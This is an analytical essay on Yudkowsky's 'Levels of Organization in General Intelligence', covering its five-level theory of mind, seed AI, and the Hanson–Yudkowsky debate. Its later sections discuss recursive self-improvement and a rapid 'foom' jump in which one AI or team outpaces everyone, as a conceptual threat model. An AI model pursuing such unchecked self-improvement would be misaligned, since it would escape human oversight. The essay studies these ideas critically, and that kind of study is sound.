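# Yudkowsky's "Levels of Organization in General Intelligence" and the claim that design matters more than scale

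## What the paper set out to do, and why it rejected a single principle of intelligence

*Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (LOGI, 2002), by Eliezer Yudkowsky, is a long theoretical paper on how a mind works and how people might build an artificial one. Yudkowsky drafted it while he was a Research Fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and it appeared in print in a 2007 book. Its main proposal is that general intelligence, roughly the ability to solve many kinds of problem and learn new kinds, comes from many specialized parts that depend on one another. Yudkowsky arranged these parts in five levels, from program code up to deliberate reasoning, and named the theory "deliberative general intelligence" (DGI). The last part is about seed AI, an AI designed to understand and improve itself.

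LOGI is also part of a larger dispute, in which Yudkowsky came to represent the view that progress in AI depends mostly on insight into design and less on computing power. The systems that dominate the 2020s came largely from a different approach, which was to train fairly uniform networks with more and more computing power and data. How far that outcome counts against Yudkowsky depends on which of his several claims is being judged.

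### Origin and publication

The Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, relied on donors and meant to build a general AI itself. In *Singularity Institute releases 'Levels of Organization'*, a notice for the Foresight Institute's website, Yudkowsky presented the paper as the Institute's "shot at the problem" of a general theory of intelligence. He wanted the theory to fit with neuroscience, cognitive psychology and evolutionary theory.

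Yudkowsky wrote LOGI as a chapter for a collection of papers on AI with the breadth of the human mind, which the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were compiling around 2002. Goertzel already admired his work and had given a glowing endorsement to his earlier *Creating Friendly AI*. In *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, Goertzel recalls that he thought the book's working title, "Real AI", was too controversial and asked friends for something better. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence".

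Yudkowsky put the draft online on 7 April 2002 and told two mailing lists, waiting for some reactions before announcing it more widely. Ben Houston's reply (2002), headed *RE: PAPER*, arrived within hours and mostly disputed points of neuroscience. Yudkowsky (2002) sent a second notice, headed *PAPER*, two weeks later. In November he still described LOGI as a preprint in a message headed *The nature of academia* (2002).

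The book, not the chapter, seems to have caused the delay. Peter Voss's contribution, *Essentials of general intelligence* (2002), was also online by that August and also had to wait. In *Artificial General Intelligence*, Goertzel and Pennachin (2007) wrote that the volume had been three years in the making and thanked their contributors for their patience. Springer released the hardcover on 30 November 2006 with a 2007 copyright date. Yudkowsky's printed chapter (2007) fills pages 389 to 501. Its first part differs from the draft mostly in wording. For example, he changed his description of semantic networks from "poisonous to AI research" to "completely bankrupt".

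### Symbolic AI, neural networks and scale

Most ambitious attempts at general AI before 2007 were symbolic. In symbolic AI, programmers write down knowledge as explicit statements, and the program manipulates those statements using rules of logic or rules of thumb. The General Problem Solver, an early example, broke a goal into smaller and smaller subgoals until simple rules could deal with each one. It solved puzzles such as the Towers of Hanoi, but it learned nothing. Cyc, which Douglas Lenat began in the mid-1980s, had a large staff type in common-sense knowledge in logical notation. A semantic network stores such knowledge simply, as a diagram of labelled points joined by labelled links, so that "canary" has an "is a" link to "bird".

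A neural network, by contrast, consists of many simple units, each of which adds up weighted inputs and passes on a result. Training adjusts the weights little by little to reduce the network's errors on examples, so nobody has to write the knowledge down. Deep learning, the training of networks with many layers, usually on a lot of data, became the dominant approach only in the 2010s. In their 2007 survey of general AI, Goertzel and Pennachin judged that neural networks had inspired fewer direct attempts to build it than symbolic methods had.

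Architecture means the design of a mind or program: its parts, what each one does and how they connect. In deep learning the word means the structure of a network before training. Scale means the amount of computing power, data and network size that goes into training or running a system. Yudkowsky illustrated the contrast with chess in a message to Goertzel, *Patterns and intelligence* (2002), sent a week after he posted the draft. Garry Kasparov and IBM's computer Deep Blue had played at about the same strength, though by Yudkowsky's figures Deep Blue searched 2 billion moves a second and Kasparov fewer than two. (The usual figure for Deep Blue is nearer 200 million, which doesn't change the argument.) Kasparov needed very little search because he had a far richer grasp of the regularities of chess.

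### The argument from evolution

Part I of LOGI opens with the thesis that intelligence is "the complex expression of a complex set of principles", and the rest depends on this claim. The human brain has about a hundred billion neurons, and anatomists divide the cortex of each hemisphere into 52 distinct areas. Yudkowsky called such a mind a supersystem, a system of many interdependent parts, each specialized for some internal function. A heart has no particular use in hunting or fighting, but it supplies oxygen to everything else, and a person dies without one. Yudkowsky thought the parts of a mind depend on one another in much the same way.

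Yudkowsky drew on evolutionary psychology to explain why minds should be like this, and above all on a 1992 essay by Leda Cosmides and John Tooby. They opposed what they called the Standard Social Science Model, in which the mind starts as a nearly blank, general-purpose learner and culture fills it in. They argued that natural selection had equipped the mind with many specialized mechanisms, much as it had the body with organs.

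Yudkowsky took from them the idea of a complex functional adaptation, a piece of biological machinery that needs several genes working together. He argued that such machinery has to be nearly universal within a species, and illustrated this with a deliberately simplified eye that requires five genes, for retina, lens, cornea, iris and optic nerve. If each gene occurs independently in 20% of the population, the chance that an individual has all five is 0.2⁵ = 0.00032, or 1 in 3,125. A lens gene would complete an eye in just 1 of every 625 of its carriers, so selection would favor it only very weakly. Complex organs therefore evolve in steps, with each new part spreading only once the parts it relies on are common.

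If that is right, the differences between people are small compared with the machinery they share. Yudkowsky concluded that AI researchers should study what separates a human from an amoeba and pay much less attention to what makes one human a little cleverer than another. Introspection would not help them much, because a person can remember a birthday party but not the hippocampus storing the memory.

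Yudkowsky did not want engineers to copy evolution, which has no foresight and can add a part only if that part is useful at once. Human designers can plan several parts together, so he expected a successful project to start with crude versions of all the necessary parts, already fitted together into a "complete but imbecilic mind", and then to use that mind's feeble intelligence to help build the rest. Even this crude version would need a complex architecture.

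### Physics envy and generic methods

Yudkowsky argued that AI research had suffered from "physics envy" in its first fifty years. Researchers had looked for one simple process that would explain all of intelligence, as a single equation explains many physical phenomena. They had picked one property after another (the brain is parallel, or distributed; the mind works by deduction, or induction) and expected everything else to follow. He thought the comparison with physics was misplaced because we already know that the bottom layer of an AI is ones and zeroes. Knowing this doesn't tell anyone how to build an AI, just as knowing that a bicycle is made of atoms doesn't tell anyone how to arrange them.

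Yudkowsky also thought the habit was wasteful. He believed that Lenat's program Eurisko, which revised its own rules of thumb, had produced unprecedented results, though he allowed that accounts of it "may have been mildly exaggerated". Hardly anyone reused its methods, apparently not even Lenat, who moved on to Cyc. Yudkowsky guessed that researchers had dismissed Eurisko as a failed theory of intelligence when they could have kept it as a tool.

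In Part I, Yudkowsky listed neural networks among the standard tools of AI, along with search trees, genetic algorithms and semantic networks. He observed that all of these can be set up without any existing store of complexity, and suspected that this explained their popularity. He scorned the early publicity that claimed neural networks had "the same parallel architecture as the human brain". He wrote that the most it could have claimed was an earthworm's brain, and that even this would have been wrong, given how complicated biological neurons are.

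Yudkowsky called neural networks "generically intelligent", though not generally intelligent, because people can train them on any problem with "a sufficiently shallow fitness gradient relative to available computing power". That is, they work where small adjustments bring small improvements, so that a long series of adjustments can reach a solution before the computing power runs out. He thought such methods might help support the early stages of a general AI, but he rejected the idea that a generic method could be a complete mind by itself. Later in LOGI he added that neural networks are easier to train than code written by people, because a small disturbance usually makes a network slightly worse but crashes a program.

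Goertzel objected at the time that neural networks, evolution and similar methods do have a kind of general intelligence but use too many resources. Yudkowsky answered that a method counts toward general intelligence only if it greatly reduces the resources needed to solve a wide range of problems, and that being able to solve them in principle with unlimited computing power does not count. They disagreed less about what the methods could do than about how much their resource use should matter. The boundary between generic and general therefore depends partly on the price of computing, which was falling fast. Yudkowsky gave no argument in Part I for what generic methods would remain unable to do as computing power grew.

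### From a complicated brain to a complicated design

The evolutionary argument is much better evidence about brains than about minds people might build. LOGI quotes Cosmides and Tooby, who argue that evolution has no special tendency toward simple and general designs. If so, evolution would probably have produced a complicated brain whether or not a simple design for intelligence exists, so the brain's complexity is weak evidence about whether one does.

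Yudkowsky acknowledged the difficulty in the case of sensory modalities, systems that turn raw input into successive layers of features, as human vision does. He believed that a general AI would need them, but conceded that human thought may lean on the senses partly because they were already there for evolution to use. He also conceded that past failures to build AI without senses prove little, since the failed systems lacked other human features too, such as two legs. He based his argument for modalities on Part II, where he explained what the senses do for thought. The wider case for complexity also needs an explanation of what that complexity does for thought.

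There is a further gap between the complexity of a finished mind and the complexity that somebody has to specify. By Yudkowsky's own account, genes do not lay down the brain's sensory systems connection by connection. They supply an initial pattern and "a self-wiring algorithm", and exposure to the environment does the rest. For an AI he expected programmers to specify the equivalent directly, on the ground that sensory systems are the closest thing in the brain to hardwired. His own figures show how much the wiring process must contribute. He put human DNA at 750 megabytes, or 6 billion bits, and the brain at a hundred trillion synapses, which leaves one bit for every 16,000 or so synapses even if the whole genome described the brain. A genome cannot be a wiring list. (It can still hold a great deal of built-in structure, so the arithmetic is no victory for the blank slate either.)

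Yudkowsky classifies evolution as a generic process, and he acknowledged in Part III that it did arrive at general intelligence, adding that "it just took a very long time". So at least once, a blind process with vast resources has produced a supersystem that nobody designed. A training process might conceivably do the same and grow specialized parts that no programmer wrote. Yudkowsky's objection was again the resources this would take, which was a reasonable objection in 2002. He came near a related possibility in a footnote, where he imagined a commercial project whose research leads it from a shallow design toward a more integrated one.

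Yudkowsky's own verdict on the theory was fairly modest. He proposed "Necessary but not sufficient" as a motto for AI research. A mind needs the right supersystem, he argued, and complexity for its own sake is "worse than useless". In the conclusion he called the chapter "a descriptive rather than a constructive account", meaning that it described what the parts of a mind do but not how to build them. He also admitted that he had not done enough to present DGI to academics as a strong hypothesis. Goertzel and Pennachin described the work as still "at the conceptual-design phase".

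### Four separate claims

Yudkowsky's position on architecture is easier to judge as four theses than as one. The names given to them here are for convenience, and Yudkowsky did not use them.

- The complexity claim: general intelligence needs many specialized parts and cannot come from one simple principle. Yudkowsky stated this outright in LOGI, from the first paragraph on.
- The self-improvement claim: an AI able to improve its own design could gain capability very fast. This is in LOGI as well, in Part III, where he added that nobody knew at what point open-ended improvement would begin or how fast it would then go.
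- The insight claim: understanding how to design a mind, more than computing power, limits progress. LOGI contains pieces of it, such as a passing remark that intelligence is "more software than hardware". But Yudkowsky also listed the brain's raw computing power among the advantages that humans probably had over AI on foreseeable hardware, and the sustained case came later.
- The small-project claim: a small team with the right ideas could build general AI on modest hardware. LOGI has little more than a hint of this, in his hope that the Institute would build an AI once it found the money. It too comes mainly from later writing.

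That later writing includes Yudkowsky's 2008 retrospective on his early work and his long argument with the economist Robin Hanson. The Institute, which had since changed its name, published the argument as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013).

Some of the four claims could be true even if others are false. Suppose a capable mind needs many specialized parts, but a large enough training run produces them without anyone designing them. The complexity claim would then be true of the finished mind, but the insight claim would be very hard to defend.

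## The five levels, from code to deliberation

In Part II, which takes up most of LOGI, Yudkowsky tried to explain what each part of a complicated mind contributes to thinking. He built the account around deliberation, the process a person notices as an inner voice working through a problem. Deliberation consists of sequences of thoughts. Thoughts are structures of concepts, concepts come from experience in the sensory modalities, and the modalities run on code.

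| Level | What it works on | Where it comes from in an AI | What it passes upward | What goes wrong without it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Code | The hardware | Programmers write it | Working machinery for the modalities | Nothing runs |
| Sensory modalities | Raw input | Programmers write them | Layers of features, and a space for mental images | The mind has no experience to learn from |
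| Concepts | Experience in the modalities | The system learns them | Reusable patterns | Thoughts have no building blocks |
| Thoughts | Concepts and the current mental image | The system invents them as it goes | A changed mental image | The mind cannot deal with a new situation |
| Deliberation | Sequences of thoughts | It grows out of thoughts, with some machinery of its own | Explanations, plans and actions | Single thoughts never add up to a solution |

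The human body has similar levels, from atoms through cells and organs to the whole person. Yudkowsky argued that evolution had shaped each level of the mind separately and that designers would have to do the same. He did not expect the upper levels to appear by themselves once the lowest was in place.

### Addition without bits

Yudkowsky thought the most damaging mistake in AI was to program a high-level process directly, without the levels that support it in a human mind. He illustrated this with addition. A computer chip adds two 32-bit numbers by treating each as a row of 32 ones and zeroes and applying a few rules about how bits combine (one and one make zero, carry one). A research team that didn't know numbers have internal structure might try to record every sum as a separate fact, such as "twenty-one and sixteen make thirty-seven". Each number can take 2³² values, so the full table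 would need 2³² × 2³² = 2⁶⁴ entries, about 18 billion billion.

This team would run into troubles familiar from symbolic AI. They would always have more common-sense facts about addition to type in, perhaps with help from volunteers on the Internet. Philosophers would argue about how the token "thirty-seven" gets its meaning. Optimists would blame earlier failures on a lack of computing power, though a faster computer would help the team far less than the idea of bits. This illustrates the claim that design matters more than scale.

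Yudkowsky conceded that the analogy was partly unfair. It describes what would happen if researchers made this mistake, and does not prove that AI researchers had made it. He thought semantic networks were in a worse state than the table, because a reader could eventually work out the rules of arithmetic from the table. If someone gave every token in a semantic network a random name, he argued, nobody could tell whether G0025 had meant "hamburger" or "chair". (This is probably too strong for a very large network, where the pattern of links would rule out most candidates.)

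Yudkowsky's alternative to storing facts was to simulate things at a lower level. A theorem-proving program needs a rule that anyone who travels from A to B and from B to C has traveled from A to C, along with many similar rules about routes. A person can picture the route and see the answer.

He also accused AI researchers of programming in what a mind should learn. Human vision comes equipped to detect edges, shading and motion, but people have to see butterflies to recognize them. Chalmers, French and Hofstadter (1992) had made a related complaint in *High-level perception, representation, and analogy*, arguing that programs which start from hand-coded representations leave out the work of making sense of raw data, and so give a distorted picture of human thought. Yudkowsky placed DGI in the same tradition, which asks what symbols are made of, and thought Hofstadter's *Gödel, Escher, Bach*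 had presented the approach most beautifully.

### Code and sensory modalities

Yudkowsky wanted as little of the thinking as possible to happen at the code level. He warned programmers against their usual habit of working out a solution in their heads and translating it into instructions. Instead, he wanted them to use code to build the modalities and similar machinery on hardware very unlike a brain. By his figures, neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, so anything a person does within a second takes fewer than 200 sequential steps, though many steps can happen in parallel. A brain might recall a memory by comparing the present scene with everything in storage at once. Computers lacked the parallel computing power for this, but they could run billions of steps in sequence. Yudkowsky suggested methods that use this strength, such as "fuzzy hashing", which would store similar memories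 in the same place so that the program only has to search there. He accepted that such an AI might miss connections a person finds obvious, and might need longer chains of reasoning to compensate.

Houston, then a fourth-year student of cognitive science and neuroscience, thought the brain worked in parallel at every level, with a few bottlenecks such as speech. He thought 200 firings a second was closer to the median rate than the maximum, since some neurons reach about 1,000. He also suspected that chemical changes inside cells carry as much information as the firing. Raising the maximum fivefold does little to weaken Yudkowsky's argument. The objection about parallelism is more serious, because long chains of reasoning are a poor substitute for breadth if human thinking is not mostly sequential.

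Human vision shows how a sensory modality builds features in layers. The retina has about 100 million rods and 5 million cones but sends only about a million nerve fibers to the brain, so it has to summarize the image, first by measuring how each spot contrasts with its surroundings. Later stages pick out orientation, motion, color and depth, and then whole objects. DGI calls the parts that extract these features feature detectors. It adds feature controllers, which run the same layers in reverse. They start from a high-level feature, such as "pyramid", and fill in the surfaces and edges to produce a mental image.

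The evidence for feature controllers was indirect. In cats, roughly a million fibers run to the visual cortex from a relay station deeper in the brain, and about ten million run back. Neuroscientists had no agreed explanation for the returning fibers, and Yudkowsky admitted that their theories allowed for feature controllers but did not include them. Houston replied that quite a few papers linked these fibers to the control of image contrast. The feedback could serve several functions, and mental imagery might not be the main one.

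Yudkowsky drew his view of what features are for from the psychologist Roger Shepard, who had asked why people have three color channels. Three channels are too few to tell all natural surfaces apart, because surfaces differ in how they reflect light along five to seven dimensions. But three are just enough to cancel out changes in natural daylight, which varies along only three dimensions, according to measurements under 622 conditions. This is why a lemon looks the same yellow at noon and at sunset. Yudkowsky concluded that a modality exists mainly to make the same thing look the same when conditions change.

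Yudkowsky advised giving an early AI simple virtual environments and sensory modalities suited to them, rather than human senses. His candidates, from easiest to hardest, were colliding billiard balls, a 100-by-100 Go board, and computer code. The AI would read the true state of its environment directly, without reconstructing it from anything like light. He called this shortcut dangerous because it departs so far from biology, but he thought it would save a great deal of work.

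The modality for code is the most original of these proposals. It would let an AI see two different programs as the same algorithm, much as a person recognizes a chess pawn from different angles. Yudkowsky's test case was the Fibonacci sequence, which one program can compute by calling itself and another by running a loop. No procedure can decide for every pair of programs whether they do the same thing, so the modality could work only on the kinds of program that occur in practice. Yudkowsky wanted such a limit anyway, because human vision is also built for ordinary scenes and not for random dots. He thought a modality that handled every program equally well was probably a design error. He compared human programmers to painters without a visual cortex, and expected an AI with this modality to have a large advantage over them. He left open which features the modality should extract.

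### Concept kernels and the triangular light bulb

Concepts are the first level that the system has to learn for itself. At the center of each is a concept kernel, a stored pattern that the mind abstracts from sensory experience. Yudkowsky made three demands on any way of representing kernels:

- The mind must be able to use the kernel both to recognize the concept in an image and to apply it to one.
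- The kernel must have enough internal structure for concepts to combine.
- The mind must be able to learn new kernels from experience with a feasible amount of computing.

To show how much work it takes to combine concepts, Yudkowsky asked readers to close their eyes and picture a triangular light bulb. He saw a pyramid with smoothed edges and a bulb on its square base. He guessed that his mind had first picked out shape as the relevant aspect of "triangular", ignoring the color or line width of any triangle it remembered. When imposing a flat triangle on a solid bulb produced a conflict, his mind resolved it with the neighboring concept "pyramid". The feature controllers then filled in the pyramid from the general shape down to the surfaces.

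Another conflict followed. Light bulbs are made of glass, so the imagined pyramid was too, and a glass pyramid has sharp edges that could cut someone. The detectors that notice sharp glass in real life presumably reacted to the imagined glass as well, and the image changed to one with smooth edges. All this took less than a second. Yudkowsky named the process "holonic conflict resolution", in which an image takes shape from large features to small ones and each layer either settles a conflict or passes it back up. He offered the exercise as an illustration, not as evidence, because most of the steps happen too fast to observe.

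Even a simple concept like "red" is harder to apply than to detect. A neural network can learn to detect red from labelled examples. But when it is learning to apply red to an image of a lemon, the obvious measure of success is how strongly the result activates the red detector. By that measure, a flat red patch in the outline of a lemon may score higher than a convincing red lemon.

Yudkowsky described only one kernel in any detail, a cluster on a single feature. Suppose an AI plays a game in which red objects open a lock. It notices that the objects that work have color values clustered around one point, and it stores that point and a measure of the spread. It can then recognize red by checking whether a new color falls near the point, and apply red by loading the point into the color controller. This works for red, but it can't capture a relation between two features, let alone fit a triangle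 to a light bulb.

LOGI specifies no representation or algorithm that meets all three demands. Yudkowsky acknowledged this, calling meeting them together "the fundamental challenge" of building a system that learns in combinable pieces. But thoughts and deliberation both depend on kernels, so the theory lacks its central mechanism.

While editing a draft, Yudkowsky came across the same basic idea in "Perceptual Symbol Systems", a 1999 paper by Lawrence Barsalou, in which concepts store perceptual experience and combine to create mental images. He gave Barsalou full credit for publishing the idea first and called it one of the main foundations of DGI.

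Goertzel questioned how broadly the word "perceptual" could apply. On the mailing list in April 2002, Yudkowsky argued that even "differential operator", a concept from calculus, is perceptual, because it relies on abstract models that a mind can perceive within itself. Goertzel accepted this usage on condition that Yudkowsky explain it explicitly, since most people use the word differently. If a mind "perceives" anything it can notice about its own workings, the claim that all concepts rest on perception is easy to defend, but it is a much weaker reason to build something like vision.

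### Learning "five"

The concept "red" is close to what the eye already detects. Yudkowsky chose "five" as an example of a concept further from the senses. An AI that works with strings of letters has to find out what "hcfrb", "yhumd" and "exbvb" share that "qiqa" and "ndaxfw" lack. If none of its feature detectors detects number, it can't arrive at "five" just by ignoring everything else about the strings.

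Yudkowsky's solution was a procedure in which the AI remembers a particular group of five and pairs its members one by one with members of the new group. No object may have more than one partner (unique correspondence), and neither group may have anything left over (complete mapping). If both conditions hold, the new group also has five members.

He pointed out that Copycat, a program by Melanie Mitchell and Hofstadter, already used both ideas to solve analogies such as "abc is to abd as ace is to what?" Since this isn't counting, it suggests that the ideas are general tools. But Copycat's designers programmed in all its concepts, and it doesn't learn new ones, so it is better evidence that the ideas are useful than that an AI could discover them.

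The AI would learn the parts in order, through graded tasks that Yudkowsky called microtasks. It would learn that objects don't vanish or pop into existence, then that a peg fills only one hole, then that leftover pegs matter. In one task it would have to divide nine pegs among three rooms, which have four, three and two holes, before it could try any peg in a hole. The last task might be a series of gates, each opened only by choosing the group of five from several groups of billiard balls. The AI would have to pass ten gates in a row on the first try. With two choices at each gate, guessing would succeed once in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 attempts. The steps have to be small because an AI that tried to learn "five" all at once could not tell which part of its procedure had caused a mistake.

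Yudkowsky saw that the AI might pass the test without learning the intended concept. If it took a fixed time to process each ball, it could rely on the concept "things-it-takes-about-20-milliseconds-to-understand" instead. Psychologists were misled in a similar way by an experiment in which infants seemed to respond to the number of objects but were actually responding to the total length of the objects' outlines.

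A programmer could write a counter in a few lines that would run much faster than the pairing procedure, but Yudkowsky thought it would be worse for general intelligence. A counter for billiard balls will not count groups of balls, sounds, or the AI's own thoughts unless the programmer foresaw each case. The AI also can't take the counter apart, a defect he called opacity. Small changes to the pairing procedure produce useful new concepts. If the AI allows leftovers in the new group, it gets "five or more", and if it allows them in the remembered group, it gets "five or fewer". (LOGI has these two the wrong way round.) Yudkowsky cited Lenat's experience with Eurisko, where the hardest part had been writing rules of thumb in pieces that the program could rearrange without usually breaking them. He added that a ready-made counter would be isolated, since the AI would never have learned the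 related concepts that lead up to "five".

Yudkowsky admitted that "five" was a bad example of something designers would fail to foresee. The tasks would also take a lot of effort from programmers, and the AI would need a few ready-made concepts, such as "button", before it could understand them. He reported no trial of this proposal.

### Thoughts and sequiturs

A thought is a structure of concepts that changes a mental image. The closest familiar example is a sentence in one's head, although Yudkowsky believed an AI could think without inner speech. The changed image prompts further thoughts, which change it again.

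Yudkowsky called a process that suggests a thought in response to the current image a sequitur. One sequitur notices that something fits a stored concept ("X is a Y!"). Another searches for a cause that would bring about a desired result. Many suggestions can arise at once, and each interacts with the rest of the image before any of them takes over the mind's attention. A suggestion gains strength if, for instance, it bears on an open question or contradicts a belief, while one that connects with nothing usually goes no further. Once "X is a Y" has taken over attention, "Why is X a Y?" becomes a likely next thought. Yudkowsky treated the search for subgoals, which had been the core of thinking in many symbolic programs, as one sequitur among several.

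A mental image in this sense need not be a picture. A person can think about an object that costs $1,000 while knowing nothing else about it. If they believe that all penguins are green and then learn that the object is red, they can conclude that it isn't a penguin. The image also includes a record of what each belief depends on. Suppose a mind is 50% sure that an object is blue and 50% sure that blue objects are large. If the two beliefs are independent, multiplying them gives 25% confidence that the object is large. But if both follow from a single uncertain report, they are either both true or both false, and the right figure is 50%.

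Houston asked why the discussion of thoughts left out working memory, psychologists' account of how people briefly hold words and images in mind while using them. He thought Yudkowsky had described its two parts perfectly without naming them. The omission was a gap in scholarship more than an error, but it meant Yudkowsky passed over experiments that could have tested this level of the theory.

### Deliberation and the four bindings

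Explaining, predicting, planning and designing are all forms of deliberation. Yudkowsky judged success at them by how tightly a mind's model is tied to the world, and he distinguished four such ties, or bindings, each a harder test than the one before:

- In a sensory binding, something in the model corresponds to something real. This is easy to fake, because the correspondence may exist only in the programmer's head.
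- In a predictive binding, the model correctly predicts what will happen.
- In a decisive binding, the mind predicts the results of several possible actions and chooses the best.
- In a manipulative binding, the mind starts from a result it wants and invents a series of actions that leads there.

Inventing is harder than choosing mainly because there are so many possible actions. A mind can try out twenty actions in its imagination one at a time. If the action is typing seven letters, there are 26⁷ possibilities, about 8 billion, so the mind usually has to reason backward from the goal. A bicycle designer, for instance, might go from "good transport" to "fast propulsion", then to "pushing on the ground" and "wheel", and eventually to spokes and tires that somebody can make. Each subgoal is worth pursuing only while it still leads to the final goal.

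Programmers could write this kind of planning as a fixed procedure, as they often did in symbolic AI. Yudkowsky expected the result to be fragile, because a fixed procedure can't continue when a step fails. In his view, a mind whose deliberation grows out of sequiturs can note a question as unsolved and carry on. His test case was the sentence "This sentence is false". He thought a sufficiently reflective AI would repeat the same reasoning at first, then notice the repetition as it would any other pattern, and start thinking about it. He added that "we won't know whether it really works this way until we try it".

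## Self-improvement, computing power and Yudkowsky's later case for insight

In Part III of LOGI, Yudkowsky assumed that someone had already built a working mind, however feeble, on the five levels, and asked what would happen once it could change its own code. He did not present such a system, a seed AI, as a shortcut, because an AI gains nothing from access to its code until it is intelligent enough to understand some of it. The work described in Part II therefore has to come first.

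Yudkowsky's case for expecting large gains starts from the limits of evolution, which "never refactors its code". DNA encodes proteins in three-letter codons. There are 64 codons but only 20 amino acids and a stop signal, so many codons are redundant. Evolution can't reassign a redundant codon to a new amino acid, because that would disrupt every protein that already uses it, unless millions of compensating mutations happened at the same time. He concluded that the human mind probably contains a huge number of small optimizations but also some serious flaws in its overall design, especially where ancient systems have to support deliberation, which evolved last.

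### Weak and strong self-improvement

Yudkowsky divided a self-improving process into an improver and the content it works on. In a weakly self-improving process, the improver stays the same. Human culture, for example, has grown faster and faster because knowledge makes it easier to gain more knowledge, but human brains have hardly changed. In a strongly self-improving process, improving the content also improves the improver. An AI that rewrites the way it forms concepts will use better concepts in its next rewrite.

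Yudkowsky knew of no natural example of strong self-improvement, so he refused to predict its speed from the history of culture. Growth might be slower than exponential at first, because the AI doing the improving is so weak, and faster later. In his view, progress depends on whether the improvements an AI can find at one level raise it to a level where it can find more. If they do, a single change can set off a long chain of others; otherwise the AI stalls until its programmers improve it.

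LOGI describes four stages in which the AI takes over work from them:

1. The AI does no more than an optimizing compiler, a standard tool that makes a program run faster without changing its design.
2. The AI understands a handful of its own components and improves them. This is a useful sign of progress, but it doesn't noticeably speed up the project.
3. The AI does a significant share of the work, while nearly all the overall progress still comes from the programmers' creativity.
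4. The AI and the programmers make the same kinds of improvement, but the programmers are better at it or have more time.

Yudkowsky ended the list there because AI researchers treated the next steps as taboo, but he went on to describe them. The AI first contributes as much as the programmers, and then more. He thought a sensory modality for code might let an AI surpass people at programming well before it matched them at everything else.

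Yudkowsky thought an AI could remain well below human intelligence or go well above it, but he considered lasting "human equivalence" implausible. Humans, he argued, are just the first species intelligent enough to study how intelligence evolved, and nothing marks their level as a natural limit. AIs would have different hardware and a different kind of designer, so he thought it would be too much of a coincidence if every route to further improvement closed at exactly the human level.

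This is a good argument against a ceiling at the human level, but a weaker one against slow progress beyond it. Improvement could get steadily harder with no special barrier anywhere, and LOGI contains no estimate of how much harder each step becomes. A slowdown near the human level might also be no coincidence, because an AI that learns mainly from people could improve more slowly as it runs out of things they can teach it.

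### What LOGI says about hardware

LOGI attacks bad design, but it also treats hardware as important. Yudkowsky counted each signal at a synapse as roughly one arithmetic operation, so he calculated that a hundred trillion synapses at up to 200 signals a second could perform as many as 2 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. He judged the brain far more powerful than any supercomputer of 2002, and millions or hundreds of millions of times more powerful than a personal computer. Neurons also have built-in support for operations such as completing a pattern, which he thought might take an enormous amount of computing power to simulate.

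But an AI, unlike a brain, can add hardware. Yudkowsky pointed out that a project with an important result might attract enough funding to buy hundreds of times as much computing power. He also compared hardware growth with human evolution. Over the roughly five million years from *Australopithecus* to modern humans, brain size tripled relative to body size, and the prefrontal cortex doubled again relative to what one would expect in a primate with a brain that large, for a sixfold increase. Moore's law, which he took to mean that computing power doubles every 18 months, gives the same increase in about 3.9 years (log₂ 6 × 1.5). He called this impressive, even though he thought software mattered more.

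He also expected one large mind to outperform many small ones. He wrote that people solve hard problems in groups because they can't build "one big human", and that a single human has a tremendous advantage over six chimpanzees.

For Yudkowsky, hardware multiplies the power of a design that already works. His figures don't show how much of the human advantage came from size, because evolution was changing the brain's design during the same five million years. A believer in scale could cite the sixfold increase as evidence that the advantage came from a larger brain of much the same design.

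### From the human mind to optimization

After the draft went online, a reader named Emil Gilliam objected that Yudkowsky's picture of AI looked much like his picture of human intelligence, and asked whether he was staying too close to the human model. Yudkowsky replied that the alternative, which he called a "Completely Alien Mind Design", might be possible in theory but was probably too difficult for human engineers, who would not understand what they were putting together.

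In *My Naturalistic Awakening*, Yudkowsky (2008) looked back on this reply as an excuse. He argued that people who truly understand something can usually rebuild it in almost any shape, while those who don't understand flight, for example, assume that a flying machine needs feathers. In 2002 he had thought of himself as an opponent of humanlike AI, yet he had described the levels of human thought and proposed no different ones for a machine.

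Yudkowsky credited an unfinished science-fiction story with changing his mind. The story involved a physical effect that forced certain outcomes but was neither a mind nor a product of evolution. He had previously treated human intelligence and natural selection as opposites, and this third case made him look for what all three had in common. His answer was that each is an optimization process, which "squeezes the future into a narrow region of the possible". In an AI, this means a model that links actions to outcomes and a utility function, which scores how desirable each outcome is.

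A commenter called Roko objected that not every mind works this way, citing a program that endlessly alternates between two outputs. Another commenter, Shane, answered that one can assign high utility to alternating. Roko then pointed out that if whole histories can have utilities, every possible agent counts as maximizing something. Yudkowsky agreed that humans are not tidy maximizers but stood by the insight.

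The new idea describes what a mind accomplishes and leaves open which parts it needs, so it removed the reason to copy the five human levels but did not settle the complexity claim. Yudkowsky still held that claim a few months later, when he commented during his debate with Hanson that general AI mostly fails to work until all its parts are in place, and then improves abruptly, as in the step from chimpanzee to human.

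### The debate with Robin Hanson

In late 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky argued on a blog they shared about the chance of what Yudkowsky called "foom". He meant a fast, local jump in an AI's ability, over weeks or hours, to a level far above anything around it. (The essay *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later review of the predictions both men made, quotes his definition in full.)

Hanson began with an imaginary company that keeps its best tools to itself and uses them to build better tools, until it can take over most industries. The closest real case he knew was that of Douglas Engelbart, who argued in 1962 that computers could help people make better computer tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and videoconferencing. But it never became radically productive, lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson doubted that visiting the future to see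 modern software would have helped the team much. He argued that good tools need a few key ideas, but also "thousands of small insights" from a large community of builders and users.

Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's project was not recursive enough. In LOGI's terms it was weakly self-improving, since better software did not give the team better brains. This distinction is a good reason to doubt that Engelbart's failure predicts how a seed AI would fare, but it gives no reason to think that a small team could build one.

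Hanson also argued that one competitor is more likely to pull far ahead of the rest when quality depends on a few crucial choices, and less likely to when ideas leak and competitors share standards. He thought farming and industry had produced less lopsided outcomes than earlier transitions, such as the origin of life, mainly because information leaked more easily. Yudkowsky accepted these conditions and added some of his own. Their dispute was largely about whether building a mind depends on a few crucial choices.

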